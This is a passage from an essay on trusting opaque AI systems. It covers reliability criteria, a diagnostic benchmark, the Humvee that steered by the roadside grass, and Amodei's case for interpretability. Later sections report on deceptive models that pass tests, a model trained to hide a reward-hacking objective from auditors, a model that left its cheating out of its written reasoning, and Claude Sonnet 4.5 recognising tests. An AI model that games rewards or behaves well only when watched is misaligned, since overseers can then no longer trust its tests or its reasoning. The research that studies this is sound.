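They describe four sources of reliability, the first of which has two parts. Most of them also apply to neural networks, though not equally well:

| Source of reliability | In a simulation | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program correctly solves the equations people wrote | Engineers can check the training program, but nobody wrote equations for the task |
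| Validation | Results match measurements | Answers match known answers on new examples |
| Robustness | Differently built models agree | Separately trained networks agree |
| Track record | Earlier simulations succeeded or failed | Earlier networks succeeded or failed |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists judge the model and its results | Specialists can judge the results |

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the argument to machine learning. He holds that an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and contrasts this with approaches that require people to see how it works. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a further indicator of reliability: whether a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

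The loss of verification matters because Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger grounds for trust than expert opinion. Programmers can verify a weather simulation by checking whether it solves the equations for moving air. There are no equations for recognising a face, so a face-recognition network cannot be checked this way, and the case for trusting it depends more heavily on its results.

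Robustness is also weaker evidence when the models are networks. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that divided the population into small areas. If two such different models agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk in either. But the pneumonia researchers' models all learned the same misleading rule about asthma because they learned from the same records. Training networks on separate data may not help either. Scientific American reports that Jeff Clune's team found meaningless patterns that networks classified as familiar objects, and that the same patterns fooled networks trained on different sets of pictures.

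### A diagnostic system judged by its score

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO shows how much can be learned by measuring results. In October 2026 the company published a study in *Science* that tested the system on 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It identified the right disease in 83 per cent of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors were right in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47.

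Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe an earlier version of the test. The doctor or program receives two or three sentences about a patient and must ask for everything else. A language model with the full case file answers these questions but refuses vague requests and gives no hints. If someone orders a medical test that the real patient never had, the model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have revealed that the order did not lead toward the diagnosis. Doctors reviewed 508 of the model's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had given the diagnosis away.

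Another language model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would hardly change. Doctors also marked 112 of the diagnoses. They disagreed with the model's marks on five and thought four of those were too strict.

This is the kind of chain Durán and Formanek describe. Two opaque models help measure the reliability of a third, and doctors check samples of the models' work, without anyone having to know what happens inside any of the three.

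The system is partly readable. In the 2025 version, one language model plays five doctors who discuss the case. One keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for mistakes. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this gradual approach with earlier medical AI, which typically received all the symptoms and test results at once. A doctor can read the discussion and object to a step in it, but the system's score doesn't depend on anyone reading it.

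EconoTimes points out that the study used simulated cases, compared the system with individual doctors rather than teams of specialists, and did not measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

A good score in one setting may also mean little in another. Suppose a program detects a rare disease in 90 per cent of the people who have it, and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, about 95 per cent of its positive reports are right. In a general practice where one patient in 1,000 has it, fewer than 2 per cent of the same program's positive reports are right. Someone could explain the difference without looking inside the program, but they would have to notice that the disease is much rarer among the general practice's patients.

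### The vehicle that followed the grass

In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, taught a neural network to steer a Humvee. He drove for a few minutes while the network learned from a camera and his steering, then let it drive. According to Scientific American, everything seemed to go well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved to one side, and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time.

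He said later that he had wanted to look inside the network as part of his thesis and work out how it made its decisions. But he found the fault by showing the network many different images and recording its responses, much as Ashby's observer turns a switch and watches a dial. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass.

The incident therefore shows that Pomerleau needed to know why the vehicle swerved, but not that he needed to read its weights. An engineer who knew only that the network had failed at a bridge might have trained it on more bridges, while one who knew that it relied on the grass would also have worried about car parks, deserts and snow. Engineers can use a correct explanation to predict failures in untested places, which is hard to do from a success rate. Another thousand miles of grassy road would have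 improved the vehicle's record without revealing the problem.

Some people can judge a system without knowing how it works. mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024) replies to researchers who thought auditors needed more than a system's inputs and outputs. The post calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and recommends testing whether an algorithm harms people. It also argues that auditors should not fix the faults they find, since they would then have a reason to look for faults they could fix. An auditor can show that a lender's program turns down women more often than equally creditworthy men without knowing how the program does it. The engineer who has to repair the program, like Pomerleau, does need to know.

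### Amodei's argument for looking inside

Testing for harm works best when the harm is visible in the results. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the most serious faults of AI systems might not be. His argument has four main premises:

1. Engineers do not program a model's behaviour directly. They set the conditions in which it develops, as a gardener does for a plant.
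2. Tests reveal only the faults that testers manage to provoke.
3. A model may behave well in tests for reasons that do not hold elsewhere, and a deceptive model would do so.
4. An examination of the model's inner workings could reveal this.

Tests can miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A company that tests it in 1,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. If ten million conversations then take place every day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times a day. Testing the model in 30,000 conversations instead would give the company a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

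This calculation assumes the test conversations resemble the real ones. It does not apply to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse, because people who want such help search for the exact wording that works. Amodei says the only way to find a jailbreak is by trial and error, and hopes inspection might let engineers block them systematically.

Deception is harder still to test for, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass however many tests there are. Amodei compares testing for it by talking to the model with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you would not rely on it. (Aspirin has no such problem, since a tablet works the same way inside and outside a trial.)

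Amodei concedes that in 2025 nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly realistic conditions. Experiments had shown models lying, but only after somewhat artificial training. His worry is hard to refute, because an honest model and a very good deceiver would both be expected to pass tests for deception. He thinks inspecting models' inner workings is the likeliest way to get solid evidence. Inspection would at least give sceptics something to examine. Amodei also has a commercial interest in interpretability, as he writes that Anthropic will try to use it to gain an advantage over its competitors, especially in industries that value explanations.

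### The planet-sized gramophone

Lem's own book supports the view that good behaviour can have very different causes. On pages 130 and 131 he discusses Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human being in conversation. He imagines two machines, one as complex as a brain and the other a gramophone as large as a planet. The gramophone holds a hundred trillion recorded answers, and each question sets off the right one. As long as people ask only the questions its designer expected, they cannot tell the gramophone from the thinking machine.

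Lem's questioner exposes the gramophone by telling it a joke and later asking it to repeat the joke in its own words. To pass, it would need recordings of whole conversations. If there were 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, there would be 10³⁰ ten-turn conversations, 10¹⁶ times the number of recordings the gramophone has. Lem says the solar system could probably not hold them all. The designer therefore adds memory and then reasoning, and after some ten thousand models he has built an ordinary thinking machine.

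The story also shows what behavioural tests can do, since the questioner succeeds by asking a better question, without opening the machine. A long and varied conversation rules out a gramophone because no gramophone could be large enough. But it cannot show which of two machines is answering if both are small enough to build. For example, on a road with grass on both sides, Pomerleau's network would steer just like one that followed the edge of the tarmac.

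Lem uses the gramophone to ask whether a machine is conscious, a question he says is of no interest to an engineer. He could have applied the same example to his steel mill, but he does not. One regulator might keep wages up because its program protects workers, and another because workers are scarce. The owners would see no difference until workers became plentiful.

### A fault planted for the auditors

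People need to know that inspection is reliable before they can use it to settle such questions. Doctors trust body scans partly because surgeons have compared the scans with what they found when operating. Interpretability researchers can make a similar comparison by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it.

Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Companies often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers gave their model invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to get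 high scores from the reward model, even when this made the answer worse for the user.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to provoke odd behaviour. Amodei says some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

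The result supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much of the success came from looking inside the model. The three teams could also search its training data, which contained documents describing the biases it exploited. A fault that arises by accident might leave no such documents. Only four teams took part, and all had been told to look for a problem, whereas the auditors of a real model do not know whether there is one.

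Amodei adds a condition that the planted-fault experiment does not test. He says engineers should be very hesitant to train a model on inspection results, since it might learn to pass inspections without improving, just as Baker and colleagues' model learned to leave its cheating out of its written reasoning. Even without such training, engineers who repeatedly inspect a model, change its training and inspect it again will gradually favour versions whose faults the inspection misses. Amodei therefore wants them to treat the inspection like a secret exam and not use it too often.

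He expected these inspections to become a key part of deciding when to release the most capable models, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He did not want governments to require the inspections yet, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred making companies disclose how they tested their models, including any use of interpretability.

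Anthropic used interpretability in this way in its September 2025 system card, or published testing report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising one. The researchers found internal patterns associated with such recognition and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The conversations alone could not have shown this so directly. Most of the evidence in the card still came from what the model did and wrote.

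### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people often should not build black boxes at all. She and the historian Joanna Radin argue this in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). ArnoldIT's *Why Black Boxes in Smart Software?* (2020) quotes their demand that people use a black box for a high-stakes decision only when no readable model can match its accuracy. Rudin and Radin suspect that a readable model may always be possible and that people "just have not been trying". ArnoldIT mocks the passage for its "privileged tone".

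On this view, Hinton's dilemma leaves out a third surgeon, a machine that cures 90 per cent of patients by a method people can understand. Rudin also distrusts explanations added to a black box afterwards. A completely accurate explanation could replace the black box. Any other explanation will sometimes be wrong, and the user may not know when.

Caruana's readable model of pneumonia risk supports Rudin, since it was more accurate than logistic regression and doctors could still correct it. Scientific American describes another example, a program called Eureqa that Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt presented in 2009. It starts with random combinations of simple mathematical parts, such as plus signs and sines, and keeps changing them until they fit the data. It recovered laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums. Lipson says its models usually have about a dozen adjustable numbers,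 while a neural network has millions.

Eureqa also shows that building by selection can produce something people understand, though Lem tends to link selection with opacity. It finds its formulas by trial and error, yet a physicist can read them. Selection makes a system opaque only if the candidates are hard to read.

Readable models work best when somebody has already turned the problem into a list of facts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. According to Scientific American, they do less well at perception, or extracting such facts from raw images or sound. A formula with a dozen numbers will not recognise a face, and nobody has a readable model that can discuss a patient's history in ordinary language as MAI-DxO does. Rudin's rule would allow a black box in such cases, provided someone had seriously looked for an alternative.

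Some people need reasons even when the results are good. In many countries, a bank that refuses a loan must say why, and Amodei writes that this kind of requirement keeps opaque models out of some mortgage decisions. Even if the bank's program is right 95 per cent of the time, a refused applicant wants to know whether it made a mistake about her and, if not, what she could change before applying again.

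### Where the motive came from

There is no sign that interpretability researchers got their motive from Lem. Pomerleau wanted to know why his vehicle had swerved. Scientific American's account of him does not mention Lem, and *Summa Technologiae* had no complete English translation in 1991. Amodei's short history of the field does not mention Lem either, and gives much of the credit to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who began by studying networks that recognise images. Amodei adds that people probably had a vague idea of working out what neural networks compute as soon as they invented them, more than seventy years ago, which would make the idea older than Lem's book.

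Amodei nevertheless uses some of Lem's examples. He compares training a model to growing a bacterial colony, and lists brains and economies among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. Like Lem, he accepts that engineers can build a working machine without understanding it, but he considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to remain totally ignorant of how its most powerful machines work.
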